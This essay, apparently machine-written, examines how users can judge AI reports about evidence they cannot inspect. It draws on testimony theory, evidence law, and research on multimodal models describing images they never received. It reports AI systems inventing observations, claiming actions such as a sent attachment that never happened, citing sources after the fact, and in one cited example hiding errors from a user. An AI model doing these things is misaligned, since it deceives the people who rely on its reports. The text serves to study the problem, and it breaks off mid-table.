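# Verifying AI claims about evidence the user cannot see

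## Relying on a report of something only the machine has seen

People now use AI systems to learn many things they have not seen for themselves, such as what is in a mailbox, what a camera shows, what a document contains or whether a program passed its tests. For example, an assistant might tell a user who has not opened their mailbox, "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline." Verifying such a claim means finding reasons to believe or doubt it without the evidence that would normally settle it.

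*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) uses the sentence about Alice to show how much a user takes on trust. The user has to trust that the assistant searched the mailbox, that the search returned three messages, and that "about the deadline" describes them accurately. Any one of these can be false while the others are true. The accuracy of the description depends partly on whether the word "deadline" appears in Alice's subject lines or the assistant inferred the topic from a remark further down. The assistant might also have made up the whole answer while producing something helpful.

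A careful user would also require that the search covered the archive folder as well as the inbox, and that the mailbox was up to date. An assistant that never ran a search might also report three emails and be right by luck. The user's belief would then be true, but they would have had no good reason for it, and the next such answer could easily be false.

Here, a *report* is an AI system's statement about something it observed, retrieved or did. A *privileged observation* is data that the system received, or that people believe it received, and that the user cannot inspect, or cannot inspect in time.

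### How data reaches the model and then the user

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to carry out tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. When it answers, it can draw on what it learned in training and on its context, which is the text the surrounding software gives it. A multimodal model also takes in other data, such as images, audio or video. A false report can start in the model or in the system around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, distinguishes models such as GPT-5 from systems such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

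Retrieval and tool calls are two common ways to get outside information into a model's context. In retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches material, such as web search results or company database entries, for the model to use in its answer. Tool calls are more general. Anthropic's documentation page *How tool use works* describes the steps. The developer tells the model which operations are available. The model writes a structured request that names an operation and its inputs, such as a mail search for "Alice". Other software, not the model, searches the mailbox and returns the result to the conversation. The model then makes another request or writes its final answer.

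An agent is a language model that works through such a loop under a control program, using tools to gather information (such as by reading an email) or change something (such as by making a bank transfer). *Sapien* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do, classifies the personal assistants Muse and Gemini Spark as agents.

The news about Alice passes through several steps before it reaches the user. The mail server holds the messages, the tool fetches some of them, and code called a formatter turns the result into text. The model then writes a sentence, and the interface displays it. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) examines this chain in a working research assistant for a historical archive. The agent could see only the words the tool returned, not the database or the tool's code. The model therefore depends on the formatter's text much as the user depends on the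 model's.

More information is lost when the agent reports to the user. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web-browsing agents, describes a summary that presents a product as meeting all the user's constraints, although the agent failed to apply the correct filters and missed a product that qualified. A link to the page may not be enough to check the summary, because the page can open without the filters and sorting the agent had set. A full record of the agent's actions would show the mistake, but most systems that provide such records are designed for developers looking for bugs.

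### Six questions about a report

*Occurrence* is whether the system received the input or performed the action it reports. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked multimodal models about images without supplying any, and the models often described one anyway, with no sign of doubt. The same thing can happen to a user whose upload fails. A system can also report an action it didn't perform. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent sent a new employee a welcome email that mentioned an attached handbook, but the tool call contained no attachment.

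*Origin* is whether the data came unaltered from the named source. The archive Jeffries studied used separate sets of plain integers to number documents and scanned pages. All but two of its 17,807 document numbers were also valid scan numbers for unrelated items. An agent cited a document number as a scan number, and the reference looked valid but pointed to the wrong item.

*Support* is whether the data bears out the report. Basu planted errors in test answers, including a count of five emails when the search returned three, and a flat statement that Alice is worried about the deadline when she never wrote that. Different claims need different support. A user with the tool's output could check "Alice sent you 3 emails" against it directly. "Alice seems worried" is an inference, and the emails may make it reasonable without stating it. "No emails matched" is a claim of absence, which needs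 a search that returned no results.

*Use* is whether the system produced the report from the data it cites. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes post-rationalization, in which the model's answer reflects what it absorbed in training and the model cites a document that happens to agree. A reader who looks up the document will find that it supports the answer, and may wrongly conclude that the answer came from it and would have changed if the document had said something different.

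A report is *complete* if it leaves out nothing that would change what the user concludes. When an agent searched Jeffries's archive for the year 1920, the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)". The tool could return at most 20 documents, and 4,772 matched. The 20 were real matches, but the output didn't indicate that there were 4,752 more.

*Truth* is whether the data describes the world correctly. Basu built a checker that compares an assistant's claims with signed records of its tool calls. A few claims passed every check and were still wrong, mostly because the tool had returned bad data, which the assistant reported faithfully.

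These questions partly depend on each other. If no image arrived, for example, no image can support the description. But for most of the questions, a report can fail that one alone, and they protect the user against different things. When the data came from the right place, supports the report and matches the world, the reported sentence is true. The user can still draw a false conclusion from it if something important is missing, so completeness needs its own question. Whether the machine used the data matters most for future reports, because an answer that agrees with its source by coincidence gives little reason to expect the next one to agree.

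### Lacking access, expertise or time

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) describes beliefs that rest on evidence that other people hold. In one example, a service station attendant checks the oil in Hardwig's car and tells him it is OK. Hardwig has not seen the dipstick, but the attendant is no expert, and a driver could make the same check. By contrast, Hardwig writes that he lacks the mathematics to read the books that support his belief in relativity, so having them in front of him would not help.

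The driver lacks *access* to the evidence, while the reader without the mathematics can see the evidence but lacks the *expertise* to judge it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for AI in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, where a person may miss a false statement either because they do not observe the whole environment or because they do not fully understand it. In their main example, an assistant installs software and can send error messages where the user will not see them. A user who sees no error cannot tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or hid a failed installation. This user lacks access to the error message, though reading it might take little expertise.

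Research on AI oversight has sometimes used a gap in access to information as a stand-in for a gap in ability. In debate experiments, debaters argue for opposing answers before a judge who has to pick the right one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) gave the debaters a source text that the judge could not read, and acknowledged that this captures only a limited notion of an expertise gap. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) distinguishes "information asymmetric" set-ups, where the judge cannot see the necessary text, from "capability asymmetric" ones, where the judge is a weaker model than the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes that privileged access to the text limits what such experiments can show about debate, and uses human judges who lack knowledge of the field. A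 result from one design may not carry over to the other, because a judge who would understand the text if shown it has a different problem from one who would not.

A third gap is one of *time*, when the user could look but does not. Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026), in *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, interviewed four participants in a two-day hackathon, a contest to build software quickly. All four wanted to check or adjust what AI tools gave them before using it. One, a software engineer new to data science, often could not tell whether the output was right, which is an expertise gap. Another normally asked for code in small pieces so as to check each one, but let the AI write bigger chunks under the deadline. The two difficulties arose separately, though four interviews cannot show how common either is. People often do not look even without a deadline. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content,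 and Utilization of References* (2026), hover and click rates on the references in chatbot answers stayed below 25% for every system.

Showing people the evidence closes only one of these gaps, the lack of access. In the fact-checking tasks of *Show me the evidence* (2026), the evidence sat in the same interface as the AI's verdict, and participants judged the AI's output successfully whatever type of explanation came with it. They needed only access. An X-ray would help much less if the user could not read it, and a driver with two seconds to brake has no time to look through camera frames. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) sets a higher standard, "epistemic access", which is the user's practical ability to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an output, and a list of citations alone does not meet it.

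### How far a report should move a belief

A user who cannot check a report still has to decide how much weight to give it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows what that weight depends on. Let H be the claim and R the event that the system reports it. In odds form the rule is:

P(H given R) / P(not H given R) = [P(R given H) / P(R given not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

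The term on the left is the odds of the claim after the report, and the term at the far right is the odds before it. The factor between them is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the report is equally likely either way, and the user has learned nothing about whether the claim is true.

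Suppose a system warns of a hazard, such as an obstacle on a path, that is present in 10% of cases, giving prior odds of 1 to 9. If the system reports the hazard in 90% of the cases where it is present and in 10% of those where it is absent, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Multiplying the prior odds by 9 gives even odds, so when the system reports the hazard, the probability that it is present is 0.5. Out of 1,000 cases, the system correctly reports 90 of the 100 hazards and gives a false warning in 90 of the 900 safe cases, so half of its warnings are false.

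That calculation assumes that the system always had something to go on. Suppose instead that in 20% of cases the camera feed fails, the system receives nothing, and it reports a hazard half the time regardless. The other 80% of cases go as before:

P(R given H) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

P(R given not H) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18

The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 4.6, and the probability of a hazard after a warning falls from 0.5 to about 0.34. Most of the drop comes from false warnings, which rise from 90 to 162 in 1,000 cases, while true warnings fall only from 90 to 82.

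The idea behind this second calculation comes from philosophical work on testimony. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, analyse a model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in which a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, whose reports have no connection with the truth. The listener does not know which, so each report changes the listener's beliefs about both the claim and the source. A hazard warning also changes both beliefs. Of the 244 warnings in 1,000 cases, 100 come from occasions when the system received nothing. A warning should therefore lower the user's confidence that the system has an image, from 80% to about 59%.

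Merdes and colleagues adopt Bovens and Hartmann's default rate of one half for the randomizer, but a real system may be biased towards one answer. Asadi and colleagues found that a model's diagnoses from non-existent medical images were biased towards disease. If the hazard system gave a warning 90% of the time when it had received nothing, the likelihood ratio would drop to about 3.5 and the probability of a hazard after a warning to about 0.28.

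The wording of a warning may not help the user tell whether the system received a camera frame. Asadi and colleagues found that descriptions of absent images looked, in isolation, just like descriptions of real ones. Evidence from outside the model, such as a signed receipt for the frame, could help. If the user learned that a frame had arrived, the probability of a hazard would go back up to 0.5. If the user learned that none had arrived, the warning would carry no information and the probability would be 0.1, the same as before the system reported anything.

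## Whether machine reports need a different kind of trust from human testimony and instruments

People constantly believe things they cannot check because another person or an instrument reports them. One argument is that AI reports do not deserve the same trust when the user cannot compare them with the evidence. A listener who cannot check a person's claim can usually consider the speaker's track record, motives, liability for a falsehood and answers to questions, but these are weaker substitutes for checking when the claim comes from an AI system. An invented report can also read like a real one, so close reading does not help. Users therefore need assurance from outside the text, such as a log of what the system did or a test of how often it is right.

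The fact that users cannot compare a machine's report with the evidence does little alone to show that it needs a different kind of trust, since Hardwig's driver had not seen the dipstick either. Andrea Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017), a law review article on machine evidence in US courts, contrasts testimony with physical evidence. Once jurors know that a bloodstained knife is the one from the defendant's purse, they can examine it themselves. Jurors who hear a witness may reason well and still reach a false conclusion because the witness is not worth believing. Roth argues that many machine outputs resemble the witness more than the knife. If so, an AI user is in much the same position as a juror hearing a witness, and whether machine reports need a different kind of trust depends on how good the substitutes for examining the evidence are.

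### What people use in place of the evidence

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of the experts' competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman was writing about people who lack expertise, but most of these kinds of evidence also help someone who cannot see what a claim is based on.

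Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice cannot judge an astronomer's calculations but can check whether a predicted eclipse happens. A track record should be easier to establish for an AI system than for a human witness, because a developer can test the system on thousands of cases with known answers. Roth gives two reasons for caution. Studies that validate forensic software often use ideal conditions, while analysts most need the software for degraded or complicated samples. Some outputs also have no known right answer to compare them with. For example, a DNA program might rarely match the wrong person and still misstate the strength of a match by orders of magnitude.

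An assistant that is accurate on average can also be unreliable in certain cases, such as the rare ones where an upload fails and it invents a description. Its track record is therefore strong evidence only for reports made under conditions like those in which it was tested.

Agreement between sources is easy to overrate. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so that counting the followers adds nothing to his word. If source A has reported H, agreement from source B supports H further only if:

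P(B reports H given A reports H, and H) > P(B reports H given A reports H, and not H)

If two assistants read the same faulty search result and both repeat it, the second report adds little evidence. A separate search of the mailbox would be better evidence than a second model's reading of the same result.

Machines can mislead, although some people would trust them more for lacking a motive to lie. Roth cites a Louisiana court that saw no possibility of "conscious misrepresentation" by a machine, and replies that people can build machines to mislead, as Volkswagen engineers did when they programmed diesel cars to report false emissions during tests. Machines can also learn to mislead in pursuit of a goal. In one experiment she describes, robots competing for food learned to suppress signals that gave away its location. A user can guess why a car dealer might exaggerate, but it is harder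 to guess what an assistant's training rewarded. Its builders' interests are easier to examine, and Roth would let parties in court use evidence of the builders' bias to challenge the machine's report.

A person who lies may lose a job or go to prison, but an AI system faces nothing comparable. Its developer may be liable for harm, but this is a weaker substitute. Liability gives the developer a reason to make the system more accurate in general, but nobody at the company saw the user's mailbox, so nobody there can vouch for the count of Alice's emails. Roth quotes a federal appeals court making a similar point about technicians who ran a blood sample through a gas chromatograph, a machine that separates and identifies chemicals. The technicians could not independently confirm that the blood contained drugs, because they had only the machine's printout.

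Opinions differ most about cross-examination. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the rules of evidence in US federal courts, reports that "an AI process cannot be cross-examined". Welton (2024) rejects the argument that confronting a machine is impossible or impractical. In Vanderbilt University's *How to cross-examine a machine in court* (2019), the legal scholars Cheng and Nunn would direct the questions at the procedure. Cheng argues that a laboratory treats every sample the same way, so its general procedures matter more than one analyst's account. Roth would let parties try different inputs on a program before trial, much as lawyers put hypothetical cases to an expert.

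Testing an AI system has one advantage over questioning a witness, because the tester can rerun the system with one fact changed. But this requires access to the system and time to test it. An ordinary user can only ask the assistant more questions, and the answers come from the same source as the original report. How much a questioner can learn that way without seeing the evidence has to be determined by experiment.

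Track records and testing can be better for machines than for people, but users often have no way to apply them to the report in front of them. So the claim that the substitutes are weaker is only partly right.

### Whether the wording helps, and what outside assurance adds

Asadi and colleagues found that invented image descriptions can read like real ones, but someone could object that human lies are hard to spot too. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined many experiments and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

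This reply weakens the contrast with human speakers, but it does not make an AI report's wording any more informative. One remaining difference is that a person who never received a photograph normally knows that and would have to decide to make up a description, whereas a model can produce one without deciding to make it up. The absence of a motive to deceive is therefore less reassuring in a model.

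Outside assurance requires the user to trust a log or a test, but neither has to be infallible. A log entry is useful if it is much more likely to appear when a search took place than when none did. A mail server's own log would normally have no entry if there was no search, whereas the assistant's sentence might be the same either way. The user therefore needs outside assurance when the wording does not separate real reports from invented ones and the assistant has no relevant track record. Not every report needs its own check, because a good record under similar conditions is also evidence from outside the text, and it may be enough when a mistake would do little harm.

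### What theories of testimony imply for a machine speaker

Philosophers disagree about whether a listener needs evidence that a speaker is reliable before believing them. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), held that testimony deserves belief because experience shows that reports usually match the facts. He thought listeners should be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, have a stake in what they say, or speak hesitantly or too insistently. Hume's view requires no special kind of trust for machines, only evidence that this kind of report from this kind of system is usually true. Confident wording, one of Hume's cues, may be useless for judging a machine's report.

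C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), objects that nobody has personally checked enough reports to establish that people are generally reliable. Most of what Hume calls experience is other people's experience, which we learn about through testimony. This objection is weaker against a demand for evidence about one AI system, since a tester can compare its reports with known answers. But a user who reads the test results relies on the tester's testimony, and so still needs the kind of trust we place in people.

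Coady also argues that we could not understand a community's language if its members' reports were mostly false, because we learn what words mean partly by matching them to the world. This argument gives some general support to human testimony but little to the reports of a language model, which takes its language from human writing. We could understand the model's sentences even if it had invented every observation it reported.

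Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), based default trust in testimony on two complementary natural tendencies, to tell the truth and to believe what others tell us. A fluent machine may lead people to believe it without having a tendency to tell the truth. Training might produce a similar tendency, but Reid's argument cannot show that it has, because the argument rests on human nature.

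Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) is easier to extend to machines. Burge holds that a person is entitled to accept something intelligible that is presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. He argues that intelligible statements are a sign of a rational source. In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), he applied related ideas to reliance on computers in mathematics. Even if his principle covers AI assistants, a user who knows that a model often describes images it never received has such a reason not to accept its next description, at least until there is evidence that an image arrived.

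Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth and invites the listener to rely on that responsibility. Footprints and photographs are different because they are evidence regardless of what anyone intended. If an AI system cannot take responsibility, its report can still be evidence, but the user lacks the assurance Moran describes. A person who checks an AI summary and sends it to a colleague as their own does give that assurance.

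Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, in *AI Assertion* (2025), argue that a machine can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. They argue that models trained to be correct may meet the first condition but fail the second. Ori Freiman, in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024), finds that such beliefs do not quite fit the categories of testimony-based or instrument-based belief, and proposes a separate category of technology-based belief.

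Roth takes a more practical approach. She accepts that machines cannot intend to lie, but argues that the law should allow their credibility to be tested if doing so helps courts reach accurate decisions. She also rejects the idea that the programmer is the real speaker, since designing a machine to observe events does not make someone a witness to them. By contrast, a lawyer's *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) argues that AI outputs are not testimony and express no human opinion. For a user deciding what to believe, the evidence matters more than whether an output is called testimony. Only Moran's theory makes machine reports different in kind from human testimony, and the assurance they lack under his theory is also missing from thermometer readings.

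### Thermometers and systems that also infer

A liquid thermometer works because the liquid expands as it warms. The maker can mark the level in melting ice and in boiling water, divide the distance between the marks into degrees, and test the result against a better instrument. If the thermometer is accurate to within half a degree and reads 21.0, the user can conclude that the temperature at the bulb is between 20.5 and 21.5 without judging whether the thermometer is honest.

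The limit on error holds only if the instrument is sound and in the right place. Roth describes a thermometer placed in front of an air-conditioning duct. It gives a correct reading of the cold air but a misleading one of the room. A failing battery can also make an eight look like a six on a digital display. But these faults are few and familiar, and a user can often find them by moving the thermometer or comparing it with another.

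An assistant that reads the same thermometer through a tool might lose the connection in one conversation in a hundred and make up a plausible temperature. The half-degree limit would not apply to its reports. Its average error might still be very small, because a plausible room temperature is usually close to the real one. But the invented temperatures would be most wrong when the room was unusually hot or cold, which is when the user most needs the reading.

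The assistant may also report, "The nursery is 15 degrees, so the heating has probably failed." The temperature comes from the sensor, but the heating failure is an inference, and someone might have opened a window instead. Calibrating the sensor supports only the temperature claim. "The nursery is too cold because of the boiler" is harder to assess because it combines observation and inference without giving the reading. The word "probably" must be tested separately. Roth imagines an AI system reporting that a person "most likely" died of a certain condition, when jurors do not know what level of certainty the phrase represents.

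Many machines fall between these two cases. A breath-alcohol device must distinguish alcohol from similar substances such as acetone, then convert the amount in the breath to an amount in the blood using an assumed ratio. An expert review of the code of one such device, the Alcotest 7110, found it generally reliable but with several shortcomings, and New Jersey's highest court required changes. The more assumptions a machine uses to turn a sensor reading into a result, the less a user can learn from calibrating the sensor alone.

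### Roth's safeguards and proposed Rule 707

US courts have not settled how to treat machine reports. In a case that Roth discusses, Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado denied illegally re-entering the United States, saying officers had arrested him in Mexico. An officer had put GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a digital tack north of the border. The appeals court accepted that a tack placed by hand would be "classic hearsay", an out-of-court statement offered as true. It treated the automatic tack more like a physical object, which a party has to authenticate.

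Roth thinks this overlooks what she calls "black box dangers". A machine may be designed to give false results, may express its results unclearly, or may analyse the data wrongly. She does not want to exclude machine evidence in general, partly because it is often better than human evidence. The safeguards she proposes include testing during design, access to the program before trial, challenges to the machine's credibility and, for some risky machines, a requirement for corroboration. Her later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, finds similar gaps in how courts examine information from animals and absent human speakers, so the weakness of cross-examination is not limited to machines.

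Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would address part of this problem. Rule 702 already requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods, but it may not apply when a party presents a machine's conclusion without an expert. The original draft of Rule 707, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, applied the same standards to "machine-generated evidence" but exempted "basic scientific instruments".

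The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the rule would encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. Roth replied in a comment letter, quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, that existing law already lets parties present AI evidence without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reported that most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

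The committee's revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead and drops the exemption for instruments. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft's note lists what courts should consider: whether the tests resembled the case at hand, what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have examined the system. The note also states that a certificate of authenticity does not establish reliability.

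Proposed FRE 707 is not in force. On May 7, 2026, the Advisory Committee decided not to seek public comment on the revised draft and to consult technology experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

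Even if the revised rule took effect, it would cover only AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. An AI diagnosis could qualify. An AI's statement that Alice sent three emails probably would not, because counting emails takes access to the mailbox but no expertise.

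## Descriptions of images and sensor data the model did not receive or did not use

An image can fail to reach a model because the upload fails, the user forgets to attach the file, or one program drops the image before passing the question to another.

Asadi and colleagues use the term *mirage* for a description that a model confidently gives of an image it did not receive, without mentioning that anything is missing. They distinguish it from the usual kind of hallucination, in which a model that did receive an image adds details or gets them wrong. A mirage can be correct if the invented image happens to resemble the real one.

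### How often models describe absent images

To measure this, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, with ten in each of 20 categories such as radiology, handwriting and satellite views. A typical question is what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray. The models received the questions with no images and no other instructions. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and every response that did neither counted as a mirage.

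On average, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, which is common in tests of such models, raised most rates to between 90% and 100%. Ordinary chat interfaces produced fewer mirages than developer APIs, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed most of that advantage. Software that records an attachment and then loses the file could give the model the same misleading cue.

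The invented details were often specific. When asked about the tissue on a microscope slide that was not provided, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle. Gemini-3-Pro counted ninety-eight people in a crowd photograph that did not exist. Precise detail is some evidence that a human witness was present, but much weaker evidence that a model received an image.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. Its invented diagnoses were biased towards disease. The model often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but diseases together were more common, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The study tested only one model this way, with a prompt that said an image was attached, so the frequencies may differ for other models and prompts.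 Invented findings can also give false reassurance. For example, GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality in a chest X-ray it had not received.

OpenAI tested its models on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the charts removed. According to its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking was more willing than earlier models to make up an answer. OpenAI found that this was partly because some prompts had strict output requirements, such as replying only with an integer, which left no room to point out that the chart was missing. In *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), Miah, Haque and colleagues tested 14 models on 19,004 samples from ten fields and found mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0%.

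Anthropic's recent models appear to invent missing inputs less often. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing missing context, such as an absent attachment, in 93.8% of cases, compared with 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a further significant drop in invented inputs. Its measure covers files, tool outputs and earlier user messages, so it does not show how often these models describe absent images.

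### Why accuracy and reasoning do not reveal the failure

Developers usually measure how well a model understands images with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Asadi and colleagues gave models the questions from six benchmarks without the images and calculated a *mirage score*:

Mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

MicroVQA, for example, has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of them (456) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score, the first accuracy divided by the second, was therefore about 71%. Across four models and six benchmarks, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without the images, and the medical benchmarks tended to have the highest mirage scores.

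The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. MicroVQA questions have at most five options, so random guessing would get at least 20% right and give GPT-5.1 a mirage score of about 33%. On yes/no questions, a model that scored 80% with the images would have a mirage score above 60% if it guessed at random without them.

Images can add more to a model's accuracy than it achieves without them. Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 MicroVQA questions (32.1%) correctly without images and scored 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points. Its mirage score, which is its accuracy without images as a share of its accuracy with them, was about 47%. These figures come from Asadi and colleagues, but they conflict with the paper's statement that accuracy without images exceeded what the images added for every model and benchmark.

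In their most striking result, they trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, the model beat much larger models that had the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have relied on regularities in the questions and answers. The result is better evidence about the benchmark than about the larger models, which had not had the same training on its questions, but it shows that a model can score very high without seeing the X-rays.

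A model's written reasoning is no more help. Models given no images seldom wrote that they were using a shortcut, and instead described an image that would justify the answer they chose. If a model writes that a white patch in the lower left lung indicates pneumonia, that description may come from the X-ray or from the model's knowledge of what pneumonia usually looks like.

Benchmark designers have tried to find questions that do not need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess than when they left out the image without comment, on all three benchmarks they compared. On MMMU-Pro, its score when told to guess was lower in 23 of the 30 academic subjects, higher in five and the same in two. They suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the question, whereas a model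 that answers as if it had the image also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark, but they did not identify the mechanism. The guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, so the instruction to guess was not the only difference between the two conditions. Still, a guessing test may underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

Asadi and colleagues therefore propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly when the image is removed without telling the model. This left 240 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below chance, likely in part because the filter keeps questions whose wording points towards a wrong answer, so the fall makes the model seem to use the images less than it does. The researchers recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models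 used in the filtering.

### How training can reward a model for ignoring images

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way models learn. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, learns from examples that each contain an image V, a question Q and an answer A. Training reduces the *loss*, a penalty that is smaller when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. Compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores the image. The difference between their losses is:

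H(A given Q) − H(A given Q and V)

Here H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer still is. The difference is the information the image adds once the question is known.

Suppose the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is no in 95% of the training examples, and the image always shows the answer. A model that ignores every image and assigns 95% probability to "no" has an average loss only about 0.29 bits per question higher than a model that reads every image perfectly. If the answers were split evenly, the best a model could do without the images would be a full bit worse. The more predictable the answers are from the questions, the less training rewards the model for using the images.

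This applies more in some subjects than in others. In the ten fields that Ahmed and colleagues studied, images raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points. In fields near the top of that range, a model that ignored the images would do badly, so the argument explains much less.

The second part of Ahmed and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary training data contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the loss does not depend on what the model does in those cases. They suppose that the model fills the gap with the kind of image it would expect from the question. This would also explain the bias towards disease, since images tend to enter collections because they show something noteworthy. What happens inside the model is hard to confirm, but one experiment supports the point about training data. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on valid images alone,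 its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 44.7% to 96.4%.

### Looking for signs of a mirage

A model's internal activity might show whether it is answering from the image. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues tested this in *Mirage Probes* (2026), mainly on two openly available models. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if the response without it gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said without the image that it could not answer. They then found pairs of rephrased questions about the same image whose responses had received different labels, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish those responses using the model's internal activity.

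On three benchmarks, a basic probe applied to one response at a time was right in 57–75% of cases when it used the main stream of activity passing through the model's layers, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes that used the difference between the two responses in a pair did much better, reaching 97.4% for one model on radiology questions. A user normally has one response and no labelled partner to compare it with, so the lower figures are a better guide to practical use.

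The labels are also approximate. A model might examine an X-ray, find what the question had led it to expect, and give the same answer it would have given without the X-ray. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In the first, the model internally forms something like a false image, and in the second, it answers directly from the text. If so, removing textual clues from benchmarks would address only the second kind. They have not yet tested this distinction by intervening in the models.

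Miah and colleagues instead check the input before releasing the answer, using a separate model, CLIP, to measure how well the image matches the question. This reduced the mirage rate to 7.5%, or to between 5.9% and 7.2% when combined with other signals. The check can catch a blank or unrelated image, but it does not show whether the model used an image that did match.

### Training models to decline

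Ahmed and colleagues tried to correct the behaviour. They first trained the part of the model that connects images to language to distinguish the right image for a question from wrong ones. They then trained the language part on four versions of each question, which came with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field or a wrong image from another field. The model had to answer when it was given the right image and decline in the other three cases.

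The researchers ran this training 15 times with ten different models. The models produced mirages on 45.0–88.2% of the blank and wrong images before training and on 2.9–18.1% afterwards. On MMStar, a separate benchmark for which the researchers chose wrong images by a different method, the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 38.0% to 5.2%. The true rates may be lower, because the automatic judge tended to count more mirages than human reviewers did.

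Further experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-7B used only the second stage and showed which examples mattered. The middle columns below give the mirage rate for each kind of bad input, and the last column gives the proportion of valid images for which the model failed to answer.

| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Valid image declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
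| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid images, with some unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four versions | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

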